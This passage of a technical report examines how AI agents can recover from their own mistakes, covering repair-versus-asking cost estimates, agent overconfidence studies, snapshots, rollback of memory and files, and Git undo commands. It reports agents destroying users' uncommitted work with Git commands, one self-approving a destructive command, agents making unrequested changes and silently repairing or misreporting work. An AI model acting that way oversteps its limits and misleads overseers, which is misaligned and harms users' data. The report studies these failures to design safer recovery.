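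Now suppose the agent saves a copy of the current table before restoring the backup. If the morning's entries turn out to matter, someone can put the table back in 2 minutes and merge the prices in 40, so restoring immediately loses about 4 minutes on average. The copy keeps the entries recoverable, as waiting would have, but with much less time lost. This works only if the owner learns of the restoration soon enough to notice that the entries are missing and ask for them.

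Waiting has value only if something can resolve the uncertainty in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original paper assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. In the shop, the owner knows about the morning's entries and the agent will find out only by asking, so an agent that stops without asking delays the work and learns nothing. Asking a night-shift worker who has never seen the price list is hardly any better.

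The OECD's chapter also discusses climate policy, where both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions, and warming continues during a delay. The shop has the same problem while refunds are going out.

### Where the estimate of success comes from

The agent has just changed ten times too many rows, which is evidence about its reliability. If it also supplies the 0.9 chance of success, that estimate is open to doubt, even though 0.9 seems modest for copying 360 numbers back into a table.

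Suppose the agent understands the shop's database in nine cases out of ten. When it does, each operation succeeds 95% of the time, and when it doesn't, 40% of the time. Before any mistake, an operation has an 89.5% chance of success. After one mistake, the chance that the agent understands the database falls to 43%, and its next operation has about a 64% chance of success. At $r = 0.99$, that raises the expected time lost by repairing from under 10 minutes to about 31, just above the time lost by asking. These numbers are invented, and the mistake is strong evidence about the repair if the repair is another hand-written database command, but may be weak evidence if the agent only has to restore a saved copy, which can be much simpler than the original update.

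When measured, agents' estimates of success have been far too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and had another agent, built on the same language model, estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the actual success rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Repairs are often easier than these tasks, so the success rates won't carry over, but a gap that large would reverse the choice between repairing and escalating. At $r = 0.99$, an agent that estimates a 77% chance of success expects a repair to take up 20 minutes on average, but if the true chance is 22%, the average is 65 minutes.

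The same experiment suggests how often an agent would notice a failed repair. The reviewing agents gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 0.7 chance of success. That fell to 45% when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs instead of judging correctness. An agent that undid every repair it rated below 0.7 would catch 28% of failures in the first case and 55% in the second. Even with a flawless saved copy, the formula gives expected losses of about 362 minutes in the first case and 228 in the second.

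Operators can partly correct for overconfidence by adjusting an agent's confidence scores against real outcomes, which requires a record of past attempts and their results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence consistently exceeded success, and suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. It recommends using the scores to rank cases, and treating them as probabilities only after this adjustment. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that such an adjustment improved the estimates more than the bug-hunting instruction did.

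The timing of an agent's estimate may matter too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had agents state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, and scored how well those statements separated success from failure, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The average score was at most 0.60 halfway through a task and 0.85 at the end, apparently because agents often abandon one line of search for another. Late judgement isn't reliable everywhere, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished programs. Where it is reliable, the agent should attempt the repair and then judge it, but only if it can undo the attempt.

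Exact restoration is safest when a program, not the agent, checks the result by comparing each restored row with the saved copy. This can bring $r$ close to 1. For a compensation, such as an apology to a customer, $r$ still depends on somebody's judgement.

### How often agents recover unaided

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop programs. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on the desktop benchmark and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but some took as many as 78.

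These numbers aren't estimates of $p$, because Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once it no longer obstructed the task, even if the agent had only found another route. In one of their examples, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, which did no damage, and recovered by reopening the airline's site. An agent that e-mailed the wrong customer and then e-mailed the right one would also have removed the obstacle, but the first customer would still have the e-mail.

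Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its desktop errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, so current models may do better. Recovering from only some errors didn't seem to help much. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 18.0% for those that recovered from some and 20.6% for those that recovered from none. Part of the gap may be because easier tasks probably produce errors that are easier to fix.

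Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go to errors the agent is unlikely to fix alone, and they built a predictor of such errors. For the three models on the desktop benchmark, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed. They didn't test giving help to any agent, so their results can't show when help is worthwhile.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extra look at the current surroundings helps an agent. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on simulated household tasks, and sometimes replaced what the agent saw with an out-of-date view. They ran each task twice from the same point, once with the extra look and once without, and counted how often the look turned failure into success or success into failure.

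| What the agent had seen (106 tasks) | Failures that the extra look turned into successes | Successes that it turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| The correct view | 2 | 6 |
| A view two steps out of date | 17 | 10 |

Although the extra look changed nothing in the simulated house, it made some runs fail that would have succeeded. Telling the agent to reconsider its plan without a new look was worse. In another set of 67 tasks, it lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points when nothing was wrong. Xiao and colleagues then trained a rule to predict whether a look would help, instead of only whether something seemed wrong. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the rule rescued 11 runs and spoiled 2. A simple error detector that intervened about as often rescued 6 and spoiled none, and the difference in overall success between the two was within the margin of error.

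An agent deciding whether to repair a mistake may be wrong to think it made one, a case the cost formula leaves out. If the owner had wanted all 400 prices changed, the agent's only mistake would be resetting 360 of them.

### What people want from a repair

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to choose between repair plans. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with candidate repair plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared plans and explained their choices, and the researchers identified eight qualities of a plan from these explanations. A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on each quality and, from each pair, picked the one they would want the agent to carry out.

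People preferred fast, focused plans. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point for speed or focus on a five-point scale raised the odds that people chose a plan by almost 30%, while an extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. Communication and respect for the user's choice had no significant effect overall, although both mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and giving people access to systems.

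People also disagreed a great deal. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though some of it may be noise from long, hypothetical descriptions. Either way, an agent can't assume that the owner shares its idea of a good repair, which matters most for compensation.

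The results can't show that people care little about whether an agent tells them about a repair, because every participant began by reading a description of the harm. Participants rated how well a plan would communicate with the people affected, and never had to choose between knowing and not knowing.

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop in which an agent has already caused harm and has either 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. In one task, the agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. One agent deleted the message, checked who still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned what had happened. The researchers also tested a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that drew up ten plans and let a small model, trained on the 1,130 choices, pick one. Based on a fit to people's judgements,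 this version had a 67% chance of being preferred to the plain one. The planning instructions prohibited the agents from sending e-mail, so BackBench is a limited test of how well they inform people.

### Telling the owner afterwards

When an agent can reliably undo a repair, a failed attempt does less harm. If that harm is small enough, the agent can reasonably try the repair before asking the owner. It still has no reason to hide the repair, since telling the owner is far less of a burden than asking.

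The formula gives a rough estimate of the time saved by telling the owner about a repair. Suppose the owner takes two minutes to read the message and, because of it, catches half of the failed repairs that the agent missed. At $r = 0.9$, this saves about 25 minutes on average, well over the reading time. At $r = 0.99$ it saves 2.5 minutes, and at $r = 0.999$ only 15 seconds. If this were the only benefit of telling the owner, repairing silently would save time overall once the undo is almost perfect.

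Reporting a mistake has other benefits that don't shrink as $r$ rises. The agent may restore every row as it intended and still be wrong about what the owner wanted, as with the morning's new prices, and comparing the rows with the saved copy won't reveal that error. The faulty command may also run again next month if nobody knows to correct it. And the operator needs a record of mistakes and repairs to estimate $p$ and $r$. If agents repair their mistakes silently, the record will contain too few mistakes, and the operator will give the agents too much freedom.

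A serious objection to reporting every repair is that people stop reading messages when there are too many of them. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,920 sessions with programming agents at Meta and found misbehaviour in 29% of them. When an automatic monitor stepped in once with a correction, the agent got back on track about 90% of the time. Users never saw these corrections, and a notice for each would have interrupted them constantly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what frustrates users, has separate categories for agents that ask too much and agents that ask too little.

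But many of the mistakes that Nanda and colleagues counted changed nothing a user would care about. In 14% of sessions the agent repeatedly called a tool incorrectly, and in 5% it kept repeating the same action, such as reading a file. Users don't need to be told about these mistakes. In 6.6% the agent made changes the user hadn't requested, and users have good reason to want to know about those even after the agent has reversed them. The operator can therefore decide what to report by whether a mistake changed anything outside the agent's memory, however well the agent repaired it.

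The operator should probably decide in advance what the agent reports about a repair, instead of leaving that to the agent. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, and 4% to 24% when they had to work out whether to ask for it. The benchmark tested asking for missing information, but deciding what a person would want to hear about a repair takes similar judgement.

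Small repairs don't each need a separate message. At the end of the day, the shop's agent could send one list of everything it restored exactly and checked against a saved copy, and write immediately about anything else. The list has to arrive while the copies still exist. If the shop deletes them after 24 hours, a weekly list would reach the owner too late to recover the morning's prices.

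## Snapshots and checkpoints

The cost formula assumed that the shop's agent can restore a saved copy of the old prices. Such a copy is called a *snapshot* or checkpoint. It records state at one moment so that someone can restore it later. How much it helps depends on how the software made it, what it covers and whether it still exists when somebody notices the mistake.

### How snapshots work

The simplest snapshot is a complete copy, but copying everything before every tool call takes too long. Much snapshot software therefore uses *copy-on-write*, which copies a piece of data only when something is about to change it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an isolated workspace for agents that saves files this way. Suppose the shop's configuration file is in that workspace.

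1. The software freezes the current layer of files, so that nothing can write to it, and puts an empty writable layer on top. The snapshot is now complete.
2. When the agent edits the file, the file system copies the affected block of 4 kilobytes into the top layer and changes the copy. A program that reads the file gets the new block from the top layer and everything else from below.
3. To restore, the software switches back to the frozen layers and puts a fresh empty layer on top. The original block is still there, because the edit never touched it.

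Saving by switching layers takes about as long for a thousand files as for ten. The switch took 0.07 milliseconds for a save and 0.19 milliseconds for a restore, but finding a file gets slower as layers accumulate.

A running program also keeps state in the computer's working memory, such as data it has loaded and files it has open. This process memory is different from the agent's memory, which is the text the agent works from. A rollback has to restore files and process memory together. If it restores only the files, the program still holds data that no longer exists on disk.

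Dong and colleagues save process memory during a pause between two actions. The operating system duplicates the program and freezes the duplicate, and the two share memory until one changes it. Meanwhile, a background tool writes the changed memory to disk, in case the software later discards the frozen duplicate to free space. To restore a saved state, the software ends the current program, switches the file layers and starts a new program from the frozen duplicate. The new program gets its next command only when the files are in place.

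The DeltaBox paper compares its method with others on agents that fix bugs by trying several approaches, returning to earlier points about 28 times per task.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then restart the agent and repeat its commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Save the whole virtual machine (E2B) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Save the whole virtual machine (CubeSandbox) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
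| Copy files and process memory with separate tools | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model's reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent. If the frozen duplicate is gone, DeltaBox restores from disk in 9.29 milliseconds. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of the running time with DeltaBox, compared with more than 40% with E2B and CubeSandbox.

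A second's delay hardly matters for one risky database command, but fast snapshots make it practical to take one before every action, so one of them will predate the mistake. Keeping every frozen duplicate multiplied memory use by 4.7 within 28 snapshots. Dong and colleagues can reduce this by not taking snapshots for read-only actions, which accounted for 77% of the snapshots in a typical run.

DeltaBox restores only what is inside the workspace. If the agent has written wrong prices to a database on another machine, they stay there. Databases usually have their own method, called *point-in-time recovery*. The database logs every change, and the operator keeps the log along with occasional full copies. To recover, the operator loads a full copy from before the mistake and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the second before the faulty update.

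Point-in-time recovery can restore a database to any moment the log covers, not just to the last nightly backup. It needs storage for the log, and rebuilding a large database can take hours. It usually restores the whole database, so orders placed since the mistake would be lost along with the wrong prices. The shop would do better to rebuild the old database beside the live one and copy over only the 360 prices that the agent should not have changed.

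### When a snapshot is good enough for a repair

An agent can rely on a snapshot to repair its own mistake if the snapshot was taken before the mistake, covers what the mistake changed, is kept until someone notices the problem, cannot be altered or deleted with the agent's own credentials, and has already passed a test restore.

Gaps in cover are easy to overlook. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copies a file before its own editing tools change it, and each message from the user starts a new checkpoint. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. According to the documentation, a restore normally misses several kinds of change:

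- changes that shell commands make, such as deleting a file or rewriting a line in it;
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts;
- edits by people or by other sessions running at the same time, unless they touch the same files;
- edits to files that the project reaches through links, which a restore skips with a warning.

The shop's configuration file is therefore recoverable if the agent changed it with an editing tool, but probably not if the agent used a shell command. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an exception. If an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation, a restore brings back the whole saved file, which also removes the shell command's change. The prices are in a database, so these checkpoints never cover them.

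Partial coverage can also produce a state that never existed before. If the agent edits one program with its editing tool and renames another with a shell command, a restore reverses the edit but leaves the new name in place.

Snapshots protect more when the software saves whatever a command actually affects instead of what the agent expects it to affect. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases with a program that sits between the agent and the database. The program saves the original values of the affected rows in the same transaction as the update, so either both take effect or neither does. In the shop, that would have saved all 400 old prices. Planarian makes tasks take 1–3% longer.

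A snapshot taken when the agent notices its error can undo a failed repair, but it contains the wrong prices, so fixing them requires an older snapshot. The older the snapshot, the more correct work a restore erases. Claude Code saves once per user message, so going back also discards any good edits the agent made in response to the same message.

How long to keep a snapshot depends on how long mistakes go unnoticed. Claude Code keeps file copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. That is long enough for a programming error that breaks a test the same afternoon, but too short for a wrong price that an accountant finds at the end of the quarter.

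The operator can let the agent's account read the snapshots and update the price table, while allowing only another account to change or delete the snapshots. The agent then already has the authority to write the old state back, as Waghmare and Sufi require, but cannot damage the snapshots. If one set of credentials controls everything, a single bad command can destroy both the prices and the backup, as has happened to real companies.

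A restore also needs testing, because it makes many changes. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code's restore followed links, so it could overwrite or delete the files they pointed to. Pakhomov and colleagues tested their restores before using them in experiments. They restored each saved state five times, ran a fixed script from all five copies and from the live original, and required all six runs to end in the same state. All 200 test states passed on one benchmark and all 20 on another.

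Even so, 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 83%. Showing that the rate is at least 99%, with the same confidence, would take almost 370 successes in a row. Few teams will run that many tests, but the first one catches the most common disasters, such as an empty backup file.

The timing of a snapshot determines which terms in the cost formula change. A snapshot from before the mistake mainly raises $p$, the chance that the repair succeeds, because the agent only has to copy old values back. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while $r$ stays at 0.9, the expected cost of repairing falls from 54 minutes to about 6. A snapshot from just before the repair raises $r$, but only for failures that somebody notices. It also lowers $s$, the cost of undoing a failed attempt, though DeltaBox's millisecond speed makes little difference when most of those two minutes go on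 deciding what to undo. If the copies last until the owner reads the agent's report, they also reduce the loss $L$, but they can't reverse what customers have already done. The cost of asking, $E$, stays about the same.

### Restoring the agent's memory and the world together

Claude Code's menu lets a user restore the files and keep the conversation, or restore the conversation and keep the files. Either choice can leave the agent with a false picture of its surroundings. Many recovery tools cause the same problem by default. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that preserve an agent's chat history but miss its changes to the operating system.

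Pakhomov and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications with a shared database. In each of 65 tasks, they stopped an agent just after its first successful change to the data. They then varied the agent's memory and the database independently. In memory, the tool's reply reported either success or a failure that had changed nothing. In the database, the change was either present or absent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs altogether. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

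| State of the database | Tool's reply reported success | Tool's reply reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

When agents had a report of success, they did 17 percentage points worse if the change was missing and 10 points better if it was there. The 28% figure is the worrying one after a rollback, because restoring the database but not the agent's memory leaves the agent with a report of success for a change that no longer exists.

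The opposite mismatch, where the tool reports failure after a change has succeeded, leads to duplicated work. In the 40 tasks where the change had added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second record in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after an accurate reply. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 19% and 11%, respectively.

The wording may explain some of this, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was just the application's usual confirmation. Still, Pakhomov and colleagues later ran six more models, and the same interaction was statistically clear at the 95% level in seven of the eight, all except GPT-4o-mini.

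*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores an agent's memory and files together. Before the language model chooses each step, the software records the agent's memory and the files in its working directory as a pair. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier pair from an annotated list and writes a short account of what went wrong. The software restores that pair, adds the account to the restored memory, and takes earlier tool replies from its log instead of running the calls again.

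They tested it on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments they built from existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 hidden checks in a fixed order, and after each submission the agent learns only which check failed first. If the same check fails five times in a row, the run ends. They also tested the system with one part removed at a time. All the results below are for GPT-5.4.

| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
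|---|---|
| It carries on from the damaged state | 62.2% |
| It rewinds files and memory, and keeps an account of the failure | 87.8% |
| It rewinds memory and keeps the account, but leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |
| It rewinds files and keeps the account, but leaves its memory as it is | 65.9% |
| It rewinds files and memory, but keeps no account | 51.2% |

Rewinding the agent's memory but not the files was much worse than not rewinding at all. This is the situation in the report's opening example, where somebody "rolls back the agent" and the 400 wrong prices remain.

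One task, which GPT-5.4 mini attempted with each method, shows what a saved copy adds to an ordinary repair. Six deliberately damaged test files had to stay exactly as they were, but the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six with valid files. In the run where it carried on, it made new damaged files that behaved correctly but didn't match the originals, and it failed one check. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs each time, and all 26 attempts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the faulty command, kept its earlier repairs and passed every check.

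These results favor restoring over patching, but the agent learned from hidden checks when something was wrong, and the shop has no such checks. The improvement was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also can't restore anything outside the working directory, so it can't undo e-mails or calls to outside services.

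### What the agent should remember afterwards

A complete restore erases the agent's knowledge of its mistake, so the agent may well repeat it. That probably explains why rewinding without an account of the failure did so badly. Preserving the agent's knowledge is difficult because much of it is no longer true after the rollback. For example, last night's backup still contains the old prices, but "I have already reset 120 prices" is false if the rollback undid those resets.

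*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a memory outside the snapshots. This memory holds the task's goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored snapshot. A reviewer running on the same language model as the agent decides whether to roll back. It checks the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback and also at intervals, more often when the run seems to be going badly.

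The system raised average success for each of three models by 3 to 7 points over the best alternative, across a simulated household, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. Yu and colleagues also tested its parts separately on the science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3. The agent completed 76.8% of tasks with the full system, 70.5% when it kept the lessons but never rolled back, 69.4% when it rolled back but kept no lessons, and 67.9% with no recovery method.

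Keeping lessons without a rollback did no harm in Yu and colleagues' experiment, unlike in Zhuang and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues' agent kept its memory of what it had done, which therefore still matched its surroundings.

Rolling back too readily can be worse than not rolling back. An older method that rolled back about three times per task completed only 53.5% of the same science tasks with the same model, while Yu and colleagues' system rolled back less than once per task on average. The researchers could reset the test settings completely, so an unnecessary rollback wasted steps but never erased anyone else's work.

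When an error can't be undone, or hasn't been undone yet, designers must decide what the agent's memory should contain about it. Software that shortens long histories or passes tasks between agents may remove the record of such errors. Pakhomov and colleagues also tested this, on a benchmark where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. They froze 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, after an agent had entered a wrong value and received confirmation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from four versions of the history, with the wrong value still in the grid. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that ended up correct.

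The score was 50% with the original history. It fell to 44% when Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value. When they instead kept the original history and added a truthful note giving the wrong entry, the correct value and the fact that the wrong one was still in place, the score rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a meaningless note of the same length.

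The agent could see the correct value in both the rewritten history and the truthful note, so seeing it isn't enough. The agent may treat its history as a list of what remains to be done and skip a square that looks finished. That can't be the whole explanation, because almost two-thirds of the loss from the rewritten history was on other squares. Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

Besides being true, the note differed from the rewritten history in that it arrived as a message from the user, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own action. Most runs also used up their limit of 24 steps, although the gap was already there after six steps.

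In a follow-up experiment, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right value had no clear effect. A note with only the right value kept about 70% of the full note's gain. Telling the shop's next agent "some prices are wrong" will therefore probably achieve little, and giving it the saved prices should achieve much more.

On this benchmark, 393 of the 1,074 runs in which the agent had declared its task complete still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed. Software that condenses an agent's history should therefore never record an unrepaired mistake as a finished step.

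After a restore, Guo and colleagues' system keeps the old history and adds a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. Zhuang and colleagues also add such an account, but they cut the history back. Their experiment suggests that cutting helps, since completion fell from 87.8% to 65.9% without cutting. Nobody seems to have compared the two systems directly.

### How far back to go

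An agent with many snapshots has to choose which one to restore. Yu and colleagues have the language model identify the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure, then pick the latest snapshot in that stretch in which the obstacle is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible. On the science tasks, this method completed more than going back to the start or choosing a snapshot in a single step.

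The latest snapshot without the error can still be the wrong choice if other work has since relied on the error. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. The calendar data later turns out to have been out of date. The software can easily restore the snapshot from before the lookup and repeat the lookup, but the invitations are already out, and the new list of times may not include the one already sent. In the shop, restoring only the prices would leave in place the refunds that the agent had calculated from the wrong prices.

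Yang and colleagues' system checks each possible restore point before using it. It first identifies which part of the task failed and considers only snapshots from that part. It rejects a snapshot if finished work elsewhere has used results that the restore would remove, or if restoring it would go back past an effect that the operator has marked as off limits. It restores the latest snapshot that passes. If none passes, it reruns the whole task.

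They tested this on agents for navigation, scheduling and diagnosis, with deliberately introduced failures. When finished work depended on the failed part, going back to the start of that part never worked. The system always succeeded by repeating one or two steps, whereas rerunning the whole task meant repeating 16 to 29. On a scheduling task, the built-in restore of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, also failed in every run.

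In a further check of 47 recoveries, the system allowed 35 and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe restores among the 35 and no unnecessary blocks among the 12. With only 35 allowed cases, though, the true rate of unsafe restores could be as high as about 8%.

The method also depends on people writing down in advance which parts of a task use which results. It reacts only to failures that the software can detect, such as an error message or a missing input. It would have missed the shop's price update, because the command succeeded.

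Rerunning the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe, is safe for calculations and files, but a scheduling assistant that starts over will send a second set of invitations. A restored agent can also repeat a payment, which *ACRFence* (2026) tries to prevent by logging irreversible calls and returning the recorded reply when the agent makes the same call again.

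## Version control and other people's later changes

Restoring an old snapshot also erases *later changes*, the legitimate work that other people do between the agent's mistake and its repair.

Version control software reduces this problem by storing a history of separate changes instead of one saved state. In Git, the most widely used version control program, each entry in the history is a *commit*. It holds a snapshot of the files, an author's name, a date, a message and a link to the previous commit. Git compares a commit with the previous one to find what changed, so it can reverse that change and leave later ones in place. A nightly backup can't do this, because it combines a day's edits by five people into a single difference.

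Suppose the shop keeps its configuration file in Git and the agent commits its faulty edit separately. If a colleague then commits a new delivery fee, someone can reverse the agent's commit and keep the fee. This is harder if the agent committed the faulty edit together with ten good ones, because Git's undo command reverses the whole commit. The author's name on a commit shows whom to ask about a later change, but only if the agent commits under its own name. Git takes the name from its settings, so an agent that uses the owner's account will appear to be the owner.

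### Git's ways back

Git can hold three versions of a file at once: the file on disk, the *staged* version (marked for the next commit), and the version in the latest commit. The undo commands differ mainly in which of these they overwrite.

| Command | History | Staged version | File on disk | Uncommitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git revert` | Adds a commit with the opposite change | Updates it | Updates it | Requires that there are none |
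| `git reset --soft` | Moves the branch back | Leaves it | Leaves it | Survive |
| `git reset` | Moves the branch back | Replaces it | Leaves it | Survive on disk |
| `git reset --hard` | Moves the branch back | Replaces it | Replaces it | Lost |
| `git reset --keep` | Moves the branch back | Replaces it | Replaces it only where the two commits differ | Stops if it would overwrite them |
| `git restore` with a file name | Leaves it | Leaves it by default | Replaces it | Lost in that file |

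A revert is usually the best way to repair a commit that other people may have built on. It only adds to the history, so the mistake and the repair both stay visible, and anyone can reverse the revert. The Git manual recommends explaining in the commit message why the earlier commit had to be reversed. If a later commit changed the same lines, the revert stops until someone resolves the conflict.

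Reverting a merge, a commit that joins two lines of work, is riskier than reverting an ordinary commit. The agent must specify which line to treat as the main one, and later merges will leave out everything the reverted merge brought in. If an agent reverts a merge because of one bug, fixes the bug and merges again, it will get the fix without the rest of the work.

Resetting removes commits from the branch instead of adding one. Amending has a similar effect because it replaces the latest commit with a new one, and the old commit no longer appears in the history, according to *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's handbook. Both commands therefore make it easy for an agent to repair a mistake silently.

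The removed commits usually still exist for a while, and Git keeps a log, the *reflog*, of where each branch used to point. If an agent removes three good commits with a reset, someone can look up the branch's old position and return to it. According to the Git manual, entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 if the commit they record is no longer in the branch's history. Each copy of the repository has its own reflog, so deleting a temporary copy that an agent worked in also deletes the log.

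### What Git never saved

These commands can bring back only what Git has stored. According to the handbook, people can almost always recover committed work, but uncommitted work, once lost, is probably gone for good. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) points out that Git misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. The shop's configuration file could easily be an ignored file, since such files often contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

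Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of the reports that gave the scope of the harm, 15% involved system files and 14% involved the user's own files outside the project, where the project's repository would not help. Where the reports allowed recovery to be assessed, it was easy in 31% of cases, for example with a single Git command, and took the user substantial effort in 29%. The other 40% lost some or all of the data permanently, including uncommitted work. These figures probably overstate how often recovery fails, because few people publicly report mistakes they quickly reversed.

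A repository can contain another repository, called a *submodule*. The outer repository records only which commit of the submodule it uses. By default, `git restore` doesn't change the submodule's files, so the project can end up partly restored. The option that includes submodules overwrites any local edits in them, according to the Git manual.

An agent can add a revert to a shared branch without forcing the upload. If the agent instead resets away its faulty commit and tries to upload the shortened history, the server normally refuses. The agent can force the upload, but this removes any commit a colleague has added to the branch in the meantime. The Git manual uses nearly this case to explain a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, which refuses the upload if the branch isn't in the state the sender expects. In its simplest form, the option compares the shared branch with the sender's last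 download, so an agent that has downloaded the colleague's commit without including it in its own work can still overwrite it.

Software can partly protect uncommitted work. *L3M* describes a system that saves a file's old contents in Git's storage before one of its file tools writes to it. At the end of each turn, the system puts those copies into one commit on a separate undo history, which keeps them off the user's own branch. A colleague's uncommitted edits would then survive in the copy.

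### When the recovery command does the damage

Git doesn't record who wrote uncommitted changes. If the agent's bad code and a person's half-finished work are in the same files, `git reset --hard` and `git restore` discard both. The agent may then see a clean project and conclude that the repair worked.

In one of several cases reported by users, a transcript posted to Google's developer forum as *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, an agent in Google's Antigravity programming tool admits to running `git checkout` to undo its own bad code, which wiped the user's uncommitted edits to three files. It had also marked the command as safe to run without approval. The transcript is the only source, and an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The agent said it had the lost edits in its conversation log and offered to restore them, so an agent's log can sometimes serve as an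 accidental backup.

A better-confirmed case comes from the forum of Cursor, another programming tool. In the thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a reply confirmed that the agent had removed a user's uncommitted changes this way and called it a known issue.

Prejsnar (2026), in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, reported a worse case, in which several helper agents edited the same files at once and overwrote one another's work. The attempted recovery reportedly used a hard reset and a command that deletes untracked files, which destroyed earlier uncommitted work and a set of policy files that had never been in Git. The agent then began rewriting the lost code without telling the user to stop and save what was left. Cursor replied that work lost this way usually can't be recovered through Git,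 and suggested the editor's own file history and the operating system's backups instead.

The advice in that reply was to commit before a large job, give each agent a separate working copy, and install a check that blocks destructive Git commands before they run. Written rules alone hadn't stopped the agent. Many developers still rely on them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that require an agent to get confirmation before a hard reset or a forced upload. If the agent finds unfamiliar files or settings, it must investigate before overwriting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) arrives at a narrower guideline, that a Git command should name only the files the agent means to change. That protects other files, but not a person's edits in the same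 file. (Developers also train agents to leave users' edits alone, which a later section covers.)

### A colleague edits the configuration file

Problems can arise within a single file, such as the shop's configuration file. Suppose the agent mistakenly changed two settings there, price rounding and the time couriers collect parcels. Before the agent noticed, a colleague raised the delivery fee and moved the collection time because noon was obviously too early. There is a saved copy from before the agent's edit.

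The agent could restore the whole file, or restore it only if nobody has touched it since the agent's edit. It could also do a *three-way merge*, which compares three versions of each part of the file. If $o$ is the original text, $a$ is the text the agent left and $c$ is the current text, then

$$\text{repaired text} = \begin{cases} o & \text{if } c = a \text{ (nobody has changed it since)} \\ c & \text{if } o = a \text{ (the agent never changed it)} \\ c & \text{if } c = o \text{ (someone has already put it back)} \\ \text{a person decides} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

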